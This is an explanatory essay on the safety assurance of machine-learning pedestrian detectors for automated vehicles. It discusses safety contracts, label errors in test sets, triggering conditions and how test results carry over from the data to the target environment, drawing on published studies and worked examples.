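# What faults found on a test dataset show about safety-critical perception in its target environment

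## What a fault on a test dataset is meant to show

A perception model is trained to turn sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the surroundings, including where the pedestrians are. Automated vehicles rely on such models to find the people and objects they must not hit. Before release, developers test a model on recorded images already labelled with the right answers and count its errors. They then use the count as evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for public roads. But the images come from certain streets, cameras and seasons, and the vehicle will drive on other streets, often with another camera. The evidence therefore depends on the claim that what developers measure on the test data bears on the performance the system needs in service. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) named this claim measurement relevance in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance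 in Machine Learning*, a short workshop paper from the engineering company Bosch and the University of York.

### A pedestrian detector at a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through an example that uses most of the basic terms. A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing in a town and has to stop if someone is crossing. A stereo camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, each 1280 by 960 pixels. A neural network, the perception model, draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around every pedestrian it finds, and the components that control the brakes use these boxes.

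The car in the example is designed for UK roads in daylight and changeable weather. Engineers call these operating conditions the car's operational design domain, or ODD. The car has to switch to a fail-safe mode or return control to the driver when it is outside the ODD. The ODD is a written specification meant to describe the target environment, which consists of the actual streets, people and weather, as well as the car's own camera and image processing.

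From the duty to stop, Gauerhof and colleagues derived requirements for the detector. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must find every pedestrian on the crossing or within a metre of it, place each one to within 50 centimetres, and miss none of them in more than one frame out of five. They chose 50 metres as the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h if it loses 20 km/h each second. (Constant braking at that rate takes only about 25 metres, so the figure has slack in it.)

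Gauerhof and colleagues used JAAD, a public collection of driving video. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) describes it as 346 clips with about 82,000 images, recorded in America, Canada, Germany and Ukraine, but not the UK, in every season, by day and by night. Labels mark where the pedestrians really are. A test failure is an output that does not match the label or that breaks a stated requirement. Gauerhof and colleagues print two images of the same crossing, and the network finds everybody in one but misses several people in the other. Missing a pedestrian can lead to an injury. Detecting a pedestrian who isn't there, known as a ghost pedestrian, can make the car brake hard and be hit from behind.

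A fault is a weakness in the trained model that produces wrong outputs. Gauerhof adopts the definition used in dependability engineering, where a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This wording suits neural networks because nobody observes their faults directly. Suppose a test records that the detector missed a woman standing behind a pram. The label may be wrong, or the predicted box may overlap the labelled one by slightly less than the test requires. Or the network may rely heavily on seeing legs, and the pram hides hers. Of these, only the reliance on legs is a fault. The hidden legs are then a triggering condition, a term from the automotive standard ISO 21448 for an environmental condition that exposes a latent weakness and can lead to hazardous behaviour.

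Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes the chain from cause to harm. A limitation in the training data or the network's architecture leaves an insufficiency in the model, and some input then triggers a wrong output. Later processing, such as a plausibility check against other calculations, may catch the error. If it does not, the system can act unsafely. A test of the model alone covers only the middle of this chain, where an input produces a wrong output, which is one reason a test failure would not necessarily lead to an accident on the road.

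Test results matter for release because they go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes splitting this argument in two. The safety argument covers how the developers have dealt with each hazard. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument, and attaches to it at marked places called assurance claim points. One such place is the link between a claim and the test report cited for it. According to the paper, this link can fail if the tests do not capture the safety requirement, if the means of judging whether an output is right is faulty, or if the testers run a different version of the software. Testers judge a pedestrian detector's output by comparing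 it with the label.

Their confidence argument has to persuade a sceptic that there are grounds for believing the link, that the remaining gaps in knowledge have been identified, and that those gaps are too small to cause concern. They call the gaps assurance deficits and recommend looking there for evidence against the claim, since unexamined evidence may count against the claim as easily as for it.

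### The safety contract

Burton and colleagues wrote the link between a test result and a safety claim as a series of formulas. The first describes a perfect model:

∀ i ∈ I: M(i) = T(i)

Here I is the set of all inputs the model can receive in operation, i is one of them, M(i) is the model's output for i, and T(i) is the correct output. The line means that the model gives the correct output for every input. Nobody can write down T for pedestrians, because nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, and this is why developers use machine learning for the task.

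So Burton and colleagues replace the specification with a contract, an idea from software design:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A(i) is true if the input meets a list of stated assumptions, and G(i, M(i)) is true if the output for that input meets the guarantees. Whenever the assumptions hold, the guarantees must hold too. For the car at the crossing, the assumptions could include daylight, a UK road and a limit on how much of the person is out of sight, and a guarantee could be that the box lies within 50 centimetres of the true position. A photograph taken at midnight would fall outside these assumptions, so no error on it could break the contract. The case study in the 2019 paper uses letters instead of numbers in its guarantees, which cover pedestrians X pixels wide and Y pixels high with up to C% of the body hidden, and allow fewer than FN% to be missed per frame. Anyone writing a real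 contract has to choose these numbers and justify them.

A trained detector will break such a contract now and then, so the third formula asks only for a probability:

∀ i ∈ I: ρ( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) > ContractPerformance

Here ρ is the probability that the guarantees hold, given that the assumptions hold. It must exceed ContractPerformance, the reliability that the safety case requires of the model in the field.

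Nobody can measure that probability over all of I. What a team can measure is a result on a sample, and the last formula, with its logical signs put into words, states the hope that connects the two:

There is a set S ⊆ I such that, if A(j) is true for every j in S and E(S) > MeasurementTarget, then ρ( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) > ContractPerformance for every i in I.

S is the sample set, such as the test images, and each member j must meet the assumptions. The evidence function E turns the sample into a number, in the simplest case the share of tests passed. MeasurementTarget is the threshold for that number. A detector that beats the threshold on the sample is taken to meet the required performance everywhere in the contract's scope. Burton and colleagues write that reaching the threshold "is postulated to imply" this, which is accurate because the implication is an assumption and nothing in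 the formula makes it true.

They also say that they offer the definitions to start a discussion, not necessarily as a mathematically complete model. That caution is warranted because, taken literally, the last line is true for one fixed detector and any sample on which it misses the target, since an implication with a false premise is true. Their explanation shows that they want the sample set S to meet a hard requirement: whenever the results on S reach the target, performance over the whole valid input space is good enough.

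The third formula has a looser joint, which Burton tightened three years later. A probability needs a distribution, and the 2019 notation does not say which. In his version each input i has a probability P_ODD(i) of turning up in the ODD, and the condition becomes

Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs that meet A and G ÷ Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs that meet A ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the guarantees hold. An ordinary failure rate from a test has no such weights. It is the number of tested inputs that meet the assumptions and break the guarantees, divided by the number tested that meet the assumptions, and so every image counts the same whether its like turns up daily or once in ten years. Burton adds that for automated driving nobody can ever characterise P_ODD perfectly. Any measured failure rate is then an approximation of the one on the road, and how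 good an approximation depends on things outside the test.

### Four claims behind one pass rate

The 2019 safety case pattern contains six assurance claim points. Two concern the system around the model (whether the assumptions about the ODD are valid and whether the performance requirements are strict enough), and two concern the training process and the training data. The other two, points 5 and 6, concern testing. In point 5, the developers argue that the test data are sufficient to support the performance claim, and in point 6, they argue the same of the evidence generated from those data. Burton and colleagues put two claims under each of these two points.

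For point 5, the sample must be able to reveal faults that would violate the performance requirements (adequacy to discover faults) and be representative of the input domain. For point 6, the measurement target must demonstrably correlate with the contract performance (measurement relevance), and it must be possible to extrapolate from the sample to the whole input domain, even when a weakness has a cause that nobody has thought of.

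These are easy to confuse, but an invented example helps to distinguish them. A test video contains 2,000 labelled appearances of pedestrians at crossings. The detector finds 1,960 of them, or 98%, so it passes the 97% benchmark.

Suppose the detector misses people whose legs are hidden, and such people make up one in 5,000 appearances at UK crossings. A representative sample of 2,000 appearances will probably contain none, and it would then be inadequate because it could not reveal the fault. Burton and colleagues make the general point that a sample can match the distribution of features in the input domain without guaranteeing that it will reveal rare critical cases.

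In another version of this example, 200 of the 2,000 people in the test video are partly hidden, and the detector misses 20 of them and 20 of the other 1,800. Anyone who looks at the failures will see that hidden people are a problem, so the data are adequate for finding this fault. But if 30% of the people at real UK crossings are partly hidden, the same detector misses about 3.8% of all people there, and its pass rate drops to 96.2%, below the benchmark. The test data lack representativeness, because the proportions in them don't match those in the target environment.

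Measurement relevance can fail even when the faults are visible and the proportions are correct. The 98% is calculated from single appearances, but the requirement is that the detector should not miss a person in more than one frame out of five. A detector that misses forty people in one frame each scores 98%, and so does one that misses the same person in forty consecutive frames. The first would do little harm, since the component that receives the boxes in the example ignores single-frame changes. The second misses the person for 1.3 seconds, in which time a car at 60 km/h covers 22 metres. The score can also lose its relevance if the test video comes from a lens with a different distortion, because the model in the car then receives images of another kind, even though the street scenes in the video may occur in exactly the right proportions.

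Extrapolation is the last step that can fail, and it can fail even if the sample is adequate and representative and the measure is the right one. If the contract allows one miss in a million, 2,000 appearances are far too few to show that the system meets that limit. They also help little with a triggering condition that the developers have not yet encountered and that is not in the data.

### The verdict on test datasets

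Burton and colleagues used the four claims to grade two ways of producing evidence: running the model on a test dataset, and analysing its robustness, meaning how well its output withstands small changes to the input. The grades are the judgement of experienced safety engineers. The paper's only experiment, on the CityPersons pedestrian dataset, looks at which parts of the body a network responds to and does not compare two environments.

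| Claim | Testing on a dataset | Robustness analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy to discover faults | Gives an overall figure; can leave systematic weaknesses hidden and is poorly suited to finding robustness problems | Aims at one kind of fault, within a defined set of changes to the image |
| Measurement relevance | Faults found point directly to weaknesses on realistic data; differences between environments still need attention | Link to the required performance unclear |
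| Representative sample | Probably shares biases with the training data; may lack rare critical cases | Exhaustive around each starting image, so results depend on the choice of images |
| Extrapolation of results | Limited by the size and distribution of the dataset | No clear method |

The entry on measurement relevance for test datasets has two halves. According to the first, faults discovered with the test data "directly indicate weaknesses in the trained model with respect to realistic input data". According to the second, the differences between the target environment and the environment in which people collected the training and test data must be addressed as well. (By faults discovered, Burton and colleagues mean what a test turns up. In stricter language these are test failures, and the step from a failure to a fault needs a check of its own.)

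Test data has a real advantage over the robustness analysis that Burton and colleagues examined, a method by Huang and colleagues. The method defines a region of small alterations around an image and searches it exhaustively to show that none of them makes the network misclassify. The result is sound within that region, which no test dataset can match. But the analyst has to decide beforehand how large the alterations may be and which features inside the network matter, and Burton and colleagues call the correlation between those settings and the actual contract performance unclear. Even if a network withstands every tiny alteration of 500 photographs, nobody can infer from that how many pedestrians it will miss at a crossing in Leeds. An altered image that the network misclassifies also may not resemble anything a camera will ever deliver.

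A recorded image comes from a real camera and shows a real person in a real street. If the detector fails on it, we don't need a theory to connect the failure with the world. It is still an open question which part of the world the failure applies to, and the second half discusses this.

### What a failure shows and a pass does not

The contract is a statement about all inputs, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. In the manuscript they first submitted, Burton and colleagues wrote the counterexample out:

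∃ i ∈ I: A(i) ∧ ¬G(i, M(i))

There is an input that meets the assumptions but whose output breaks the guarantees. They suggested using this statement as the goal of search-based testing, in which a program searches for such inputs, but dropped it from the accepted version. It should have stayed, because it explains why a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. An image in which the detector misses a pedestrian is a counterexample if the label is right and the image meets the assumptions, and it remains one however many later tests the detector passes. A pass rules out only one input as a counterexample, and no one can list all the possible inputs.

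A single failure is weaker evidence against the probabilistic form of the contract, because one miss is compatible with any required probability below 1. It shows that the weakness exists, but not how often it will cause misses on the streets. One clear miss refutes a safety case's claim that "the detector finds people behind prams", but to test the claim that "the detector finds 99% of people behind prams", the tester has to keep counting hits and misses.

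A failure on a test dataset is more informative than a pass, and the difference grows when the car moves to a new environment. A weakness is in the detector's trained weights, which stay the same wherever the car is driven. A detector that misses people against snow in Canadian video has the same weakness in a British town. It may snow there only two days a year, so the hazard is smaller, but developers who know about the weakness can look up how often it snows. A pass is much less useful to them because it shows only that the detector found a particular man in a particular light through a particular lens. It doesn't establish that the detector will find him through a different lens.

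Unfortunately, safety cases rely mostly on passes. When developers find a fault, they try to repair it, such as by retraining the network, then test again and cite the new pass rate. They use failures to guide development, and the first half of the measurement-relevance claim serves well for that. But the decision to release depends on the pass rate, so the second half has to hold too.

### Why the environment gap needs its own evidence

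The collection environment consists of the places, times, conditions, sensors and selection rules under which the training and test data were gathered. The environment gap is the set of differences between the collection and target environments that can change the model's performance. More testing on the same data cannot measure this gap. Burton and colleagues touch on the reason when they list the causes of poor performance. Images pass through lenses, filters and buffers before they reach the network, and these may differ between the training setup and the vehicle. The network can come to depend on hidden features of the training setup that are absent from the vehicle. If the test images went through the same lenses and filters as the training images, they contain those features too, so the dependence raises the test score and shows up as a fault only in the vehicle.

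*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) reaches the same conclusion formally. It takes a simple safety measure, enlarging each predicted box so that it safely covers the pedestrian, and breaks the argument for it into premises. One is that the enlarged boxes always cover the labels in the training data. Another is that the labels really contain the pedestrians. Together, these premises prove that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians, but only in the recorded images. Extending the argument to the road requires the further premise that the data are a good approximation of the ODD, which checking every box and label does not help establish.

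A larger dataset does not help by itself either. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from a test in which a cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The standard calculation turns these counts into a degree of belief, with an uncertainty of only 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the sample is large. The counts contain no information about the dataset's quality, so the method adds further uncertainty by hand for gaps such as poor knowledge of that quality. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that an argument can overestimate the safety of the system if it ignores the quality of the test data or the use of a model outside its intended scope.

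*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls the difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation the "assurance gap", and argues that closing it will typically take qualitative arguments as well as statistics. In the crossing example, some of these arguments concern how well the data match the target environment. Gauerhof and colleagues require that the crossings in the data be of a type found on UK roads, that the image format be representative of what the car's own sensors capture, and that the camera be in the same position as the car's. Someone has to check this by comparing the North American, German and Ukrainian video with British streets, and the specification of the camera used for the data with that of the car's camera, because the detector's output can't show whether the requirements are met.

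A team can remove the largest differences by driving the finished car around the UK and testing on what its own camera records, which is worth the money if the team has it. The test data would still come from a collection environment with its own months, routes and rules for which clips to keep, and the car will continue to be driven after the recording stops.

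## Deciding whether a fault found in testing is a real weakness

Developers have to answer five questions before they can treat a test failure as a fault in the detector, and then as a danger on the road. Is the label right? Could the car's own camera have produced this image? Does the detector fail on similar images? What in the image makes it fail? Could the failure lead to an accident, given how far away the person is, how long the failure lasts and how the tracking software handles it? The questions run roughly from quickest to slowest to answer, since rechecking a label takes a minute or two and finding a cause can take weeks. A team with thousands of failures may want to start with those involving people close to the car, but it should keep the others, because a weakness that shows up on someone 80 metres away may also cause failures at 30.

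### Is the label right?

Wrong labels in test data have been a well-known problem since 2021, when Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller published *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Figures for pedestrians came in 2025 with *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, for which Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used set of driving images. Annotators first marked every human they could find. Then, for each box, at least eleven people per question judged whether it held a real human and what that human was doing. Multiplying the share who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing or walking gives a probability that the box contains a pedestrian.

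The original data had 896 pedestrian labels for these images. Outside the regions that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care", Penquitt and colleagues found 384 errors among people at least 25 pixels tall with a probability of 0.5 or more. In 228 cases the person had no label, and in 156 the box matched the correct one poorly (the shared area was less than half of the combined area). Depending on the rules for size, certainty and "don't care" regions, they put the share of missing or misplaced labels between 18% and 49%. Applying their formula to only the 129 errors that are clear cases at least 40 pixels tall gives a lower figure of about 13%, which is still a lot for a test set meant to measure misses of a few per cent.

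*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all object classes in four datasets. Experts reviewed 500 or 600 images from each dataset and counted the visible objects that had no label.

| Dataset | Visible objects without a label | Missing labels for large, clear objects, relative to original labels | Labels with the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
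| Cityscapes (streets) | 11.1% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| KITTI (streets) | 41.5% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

KITTI's 41.5% includes objects in the "don't care" regions, so much of that figure reflects a different rule about what to label. The second column covers objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators recognised with high confidence, so it is a better measure of actual mistakes.

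Better labels changed the test scores greatly. On KITTI, the average precision of the detector YOLOv8-L (a score out of 100 that combines misses and false alarms) fell from 74.7 to 26.7, while that of Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in a text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the detectors tuned on KITTI had learned the peculiarities of its original labels, and that Grounding DINO had been finding real objects those labels lacked. Grounding DINO moved from fourth of six detectors to first on KITTI, although they describe the ranking as largely stable. A pedestrian detection that a test report counts as a false alarm may therefore be a real person missing from the labels.

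Checking labels only where the test failed misses the errors that the annotator and the detector share. If both overlook a man in the shade, the test records no failure, and nobody will look at that image again. In the 2025 study, one detector's boxes led reviewers to 186 of 330 clear label errors and another's to 260, so up to 44% stayed hidden, or up to 66% when small figures in the images were also counted. A team that corrects labels only where detector and label disagree will almost always remove failures from its count, which raises the pass rate even if the detector is no better. To avoid this, the team has to relabel a random sample of the passes with the same care.

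If a team believes a wrong label, it wastes effort on a fault that does not exist and may teach the detector to ignore people whom the annotator missed. Dismissing a correct label is worse, because it removes a real weakness from the record. Developers who want their detector to pass are tempted to make this mistake, so the person who reviews the label should not know the detector's answer. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class, its share of the answers rose by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 6.1 points in Cityscapes, but did not rise in KITTI. Quick relabelling is also unreliable. In the 2025 study, the cheapest method asked eleven people whether a box held a pedestrian, and it introduced several hundred new errors.

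Sometimes there is no right answer. For boxes that experts rated as "maybe" a pedestrian, the crowd's average probability of a pedestrian was 0.48. It makes sense to count such cases separately, under a rule the team sets before seeing the results.

### Could the car's own camera have delivered the image?

The car's camera and image processing may differ from those that produced the test images, so a fault found in testing may not occur in the car. If the raw sensor data still exist, the team can run them through the car's image processing and see whether the detector fails again. Otherwise, it can test the detector on a similar scene photographed with the car's camera. For the fault to count, the image must also meet the assumptions of the safety contract. However, a weakness found in a midnight image that the contract excludes may also cause failures on a dark winter afternoon.

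Failures on altered images need the most suspicion. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed, often invisibly, to make a network fail. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a patch placed in the scene that makes a network miss a stop sign. A vandal could stick such a patch on a real sign, so this failure is realistic. Failures caused by noise that a program computes pixel by pixel and adds to an image file are less realistic, because no lens will produce that noise by accident. With a simulated image, the rendering may cause the failure.

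If a team accepts an unrealistic image as evidence of a real weakness, developers may waste time training the detector to withstand an attack that will never come. Abrecht and colleagues note that such training can also worsen results on ordinary images. But a team can also be too strict and dismiss an image that could occur later. A lens that is clean today could not produce a smeared image, but it may do so after years of scratches, so Gauerhof and colleagues require the data to include the effects of such wear.

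### Does the detector fail on similar images?

A detector can find a person in one frame and miss them in the next, even though the image has barely changed. Abrecht and colleagues call this brittleness. A single failure may only reflect brittleness, so the testing team has to collect similar images and count how often the detector fails on them.

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, offer a definition that fits this step. A triggering condition exists in a region of the input space if

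p(error | x, Θ) > δ

for inputs x from that region. Θ stands for the model's trained weights, and δ is a threshold that the team must choose. They accept the model's performance under a condition o, such as "rain at dusk", if

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

where s is the measured performance, τ the target, and α the tolerated chance of being wrong. If there are too few data to tell, they speak of a data gap. If there are enough data and the model clearly falls short, they call it a confirmed performance gap.

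Suppose the contract allows the detector to miss 3% of people behind prams, like the woman in the earlier example. The team finds five more pictures of such people, and the detector misses one of them. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. This includes 3%, so this is a data gap. With six misses in thirty pictures, the interval runs from about 8% to 39%, which is entirely above 3% and confirms the performance gap. The team should leave the first woman out of both counts because her case prompted the search. The thirty pictures must also show different people, because thirty frames from one second of video of the same person are hardly more than one observation.

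Consecutive frames also let Gauerhof separate weaknesses tied to the content of a scene from a general lack of robustness, because physics limits how much a scene can change between them. She extracted the misses and ghost pedestrians from the JAAD videos, looked for errors that recurred within a sequence, and then checked whether the faulty sequences had features in common. She found ten categories of error that she could assign to known triggering conditions.

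Developers who mistake a one-off failure for a pattern pay for a recording campaign they didn't need. If they dismiss a real pattern as a one-off, the car will fail every time the condition returns. Failures that don't recur on similar images can still add up to a weakness, because a detector with hundreds of unrelated ones is unstable in general.

### What in the image causes the failure?

The pictures of prams show that the detector has trouble with people behind prams, but not why. It may rely on seeing legs, or it may mistake the person and pram together for a different kind of object. The fix depends on the cause. If the cause is hidden legs and the team collects only pictures of prams, the detector will still miss people behind parked cars.

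Burton and colleagues ran an experiment on this very question, and it is worth going through because it illustrates how hard the step is. They trained SqueezeNet, a small image network, on the CityPersons dataset. Inside such a network are feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. With a visualisation technique they searched for maps that responded to the lower half of the body. Then they took the 383 test images from Munich, masked the lower half of every pedestrian the network had detected, and compared the maps before and after. They counted a map as active if

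mean value in the lower part of the box > mean value over the whole map

For the ten maps in the paper's table, activation was between 80.3% and 85.3% on the original images and between 5% and 25% after masking. The paper concludes that these maps are particularly sensitive to the visibility of the lower body. In its assessment of test datasets, it gives undue focus on the lower body as an example of a weakness that ordinary testing may not reveal.

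The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Burton and colleagues chose the maps because they responded to the lower body, so the maps would be expected to stop responding when it was masked. The mask was also a blank area, unlike anything on a street. A pram has wheels, edges and shadows, and a network may react differently to these. Burton and colleagues did not mask the upper half for comparison, which might have suppressed other maps just as much.

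The table's most serious gap is that it has no miss rates. A network can lose the signal from the legs and still detect the person by the head and shoulders, and the figures don't rule this out. Burton and colleagues masked only pedestrians that the network had detected, so the comparison left out the people it had already missed, perhaps because something hid their legs.

The ten rows probably cover only seven separate maps, because three pairs appear to list the same map twice. In the standard SqueezeNet design, the fire6 layer joins two sets of 192 channels, so channel 72 of the second set becomes channel 264 of the joined output. The table lists both, with the same 84.63% before masking. Two other pairs of rows match in the same way. But the two fire6 rows differ after masking (5% and 25%), and the paper does not explain why.

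So the experiment provides a good hypothesis about the cause. One could test it by counting how many people the detector misses when a real object, such as a parked car or a pram, hides their lower half, and how many it misses when an object hides an equal area of their upper half. If it misses many more people in the first case, the detector does depend on legs. Looking inside the network can suggest what to compare, but Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) caution in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that methods which highlight the decisive parts of one image explain only that image, and are not always robust or consistent.

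### From single failures to a triggering condition

A team with 5,000 failures can't investigate each one like this. It needs to find groups of images on which the detector does worse than average and identify what the images in each group have in common. Identifying what they have in common is the difficult part. For example, the group of all images on which the detector failed has a failure rate of 100%, but it's useless because it doesn't show what those images share besides the failure.

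Gannamaneni and colleagues start with a list of attributes from a description of the ODD, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and degree of occlusion. Few datasets have labels for these, so a second model, CLIP, which matches images to text, labels each pedestrian. A search program called SliceLine then looks for combinations of attributes that define weak groups, and ranks the groups by error rate and size. Each weak group is described by a rule, such as "male and more than 90% hidden". Some other methods group images that a network represents similarly, and a person then has to guess what the images share. *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation (2024)*, which covers errors on people and bicycles, also considers only errors that humans can interpret, because a great many random regions of an image can influence a model's predictions.

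CLIP makes mistakes, especially with people who are distant, in the dark or partly hidden, and its mistakes blur the groups. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this. Let S mean that a person really has the attribute, and C that CLIP says so. If the detector's error rate does not depend on whether CLIP was right, the true error rate in the group is

p(e|S) = [ p(e|C) · p₋ − p(e|¬C) · (1 − p₊) ] ÷ (p₊ + p₋ − 1)

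where p₊ is the share of CLIP's "yes" answers that are correct and p₋ the share of its "no" answers that are correct. Suppose 60% of the people whom CLIP describes as having hidden legs really do, and 95% of its "no" answers are right. The detector misses 18.8% of the first set and 3.4% of the second. The formula gives (0.188 × 0.95 − 0.034 × 0.40) ÷ 0.55 = 0.30. The detector therefore misses 30% of people with hidden legs, a weakness that looked like 19% in the raw figures.

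Gannamaneni and colleagues report that the formula's assumption does not always hold. For example, a small figure at dusk is hard for both CLIP and the detector. Someone also has to label a sample by hand to measure how often CLIP is right. They nevertheless report that the method recovered understandable weaknesses on both synthetic and real data and found systematic weaknesses in several publicly available models.

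Choosing the attributes in advance makes the results usable, since a developer who reads "legs hidden" knows which pictures to collect. But the search will miss any weakness that has no attribute on the list, such as trouble with a low sun reflected in a wet road. It also produces false leads, because fifty yes-or-no attributes form 1,225 pairs, and if each pair had a 1% chance of looking weak by luck, about twelve would. Any rule the search finds therefore needs to be confirmed on images the search did not use.

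The team can treat a confirmed group, such as people with hidden legs, as a triggering condition once it has established that the group's error rate exceeds the chosen threshold and that the condition occurs within the ODD. A triggering condition is more useful to the safety case than a set of failed images because the team can measure how often it occurs in the target environment.

### Could the failure lead to an accident?

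A detector's error does not always make the car behave wrongly. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that meets an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop. If it mistakes the sign for another that also means stop, the car still stops as it should. If it fails to recognise the sign at all, the car may drive on.

When a detector misses a pedestrian, the first thing to consider is how far the person is from the car. Ordinary scores weight every person equally, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that this can misstate how safe a detector is, because people near the car usually matter more. In the crossing example, the car needs about 25 metres to stop from 60 km/h. A detector that loses someone at 50 metres therefore has about 1.5 seconds, or 45 frames, to find them again while the car can still brake comfortably. Two misses in five frames are enough to breach the requirement, so a breach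 is not necessarily a hazard. However, the tracking software needs several of the 45 frames to confirm a new detection, the brakes take time to act, and the longer stopping distance on a wet road uses up the rest.

The next factor is how long the detector keeps missing the pedestrian. Misses in successive frames are rarely independent. A pram that hides a woman's legs in the first frame will hide them in the fifth and probably in the fiftieth. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of five, the chance of five misses in a row would be about one in 3,000 if the misses were independent, so assuming independence can understate the chance of a long gap. Nobody can judge the hazard without knowing the cause, because flickering pixels produce short gaps and a lasting obstruction can produce a very long one.

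Tracking can make up for some missed detections. A tracker that has followed a man for two seconds can estimate where he is during ten frames without a detection, though the estimate will be inaccurate if he turns round. It can't estimate the position of someone the detector has never found. Ten missed frames as someone steps out from behind a van are therefore far more dangerous than ten in the middle of a crossing, though both add the same number to a miss count. A tracker that ignores single-frame changes also prevents sudden braking for a ghost pedestrian that lasts one frame, but not for one that a poster of a person produces in every frame.

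A team that treats every failure as a hazard will struggle to pick out the dangerous ones, but wrongly dismissing a failure as harmless leaves a hazard in the car. Whether a failure is harmless depends on the car's speed, brakes and tracker, so developers should record why they judged a weakness harmless and review that judgment when any of these change.

### Test sets built to expose defects

The failures discussed so far came from whatever images the test set contained. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) proposes building the test set to provoke failures, applying to data the software-testing idea that a good test case is one that can reveal a defect. The team picks a class of defect, such as sensitivity to noise or a missing kind of weather, and uses a suitable metric to check whether the test set covers it. If it doesn't, the team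 adds images and measures performance again. If performance drops, the new images were good test data. The team repeats this for other classes of defect, and the test set is adequate when it uncovers defects from every class the team has identified as safety-critical.

They tried this on two models. One recognises stop signs in images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). The other marks the track in RailSem19, a dataset of images taken from trains and trams. The second model's score, mean intersection over union, measures how well the areas it predicts match the labelled ones.

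| Model | Measure | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs (GTSRB) | Stop signs missed | 3.33% | 32.6% with artificial snow |
| Stop signs (GTSRB) | Stop signs missed | 3.33% | 98.33% on images made to produce unseen patterns of neuron activity |
| Stop signs (GTSRB) | Images wrongly read as stop signs | Not given | 25.82% with adversarial noise |
| Railway tracks (RailSem19) | Mean intersection over union | 57.68% | 43.87% with artificial fog |
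| Railway tracks (RailSem19) | Mean intersection over union | 57.89% | 4.83% with random noise |

In the railway case, Sahu and Carlan first checked how many pairs of ODD labels appeared together in at least one image, and found 712 out of 714 (99.7%). Yet the test images contained no fog. The check missed this gap because someone had chosen the labels by hand and had not included fog.

All the figures in the right-hand column come from altered images, not new recordings, which Sahu and Carlan attribute to limited resources. The figures show that the models fail under these alterations, but not that the first model would miss a third of all stop signs in real snow, because artificial snow may hide more or less of a sign than real snow does. Judging test data by how much it lowers performance is also a problem, because any sufficiently degraded image would qualify. The 98.33% probably reflects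 damage to the images more than a weakness in detecting stop signs. Sahu and Carlan write that someone should validate whether adversarial images can occur in the ODD at all. Every other alteration should first pass the same check. When they added a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images, the miss rate in snow was 7.9%, but that rate covers only the images the monitor accepted, and they don't report how many it rejected.

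Even with perfectly realistic images, a test set enriched with rare conditions doesn't directly estimate how often the model fails in service. Suppose the snow figures were true of real snow. The model's miss rate would be 18% on a test set in which half the images are snowy, but 3.6% on roads where it snows 1% of the time. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how common snow is in the target environment. The enriched set is still much better at revealing the weakness, because a thousand images in natural proportions would include only about ten with snow, too few to measure the miss rate in snow reliably.

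Abrecht and colleagues accept that test sets for particular conditions need not be random samples of the environment. The practical answer is to keep two sets, one with natural proportions for estimating the failure rate and one enriched with hard cases for finding faults, and never to mix their results. After each repair, the team also needs new images of the same condition to test it. Each test on the old images leaks information about them into development, so a detector can learn to pass on thirty pictures of prams without getting better at finding people behind prams.

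## Listing how the target environment differs from the data

A team has to find out how often known problems such as snow occur where the car will drive, and what else the car will encounter there that is missing from the test images. Both tasks need a description of the target environment that the team can compare with the data item by item.

### Describing the target environment

Most teams start from the operational design domain (ODD) because they already have one. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) lists headings for writing it. The scenery heading covers everything that stays in place, including road types, lanes, signs, road edges, surfaces and junctions. Environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and the data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

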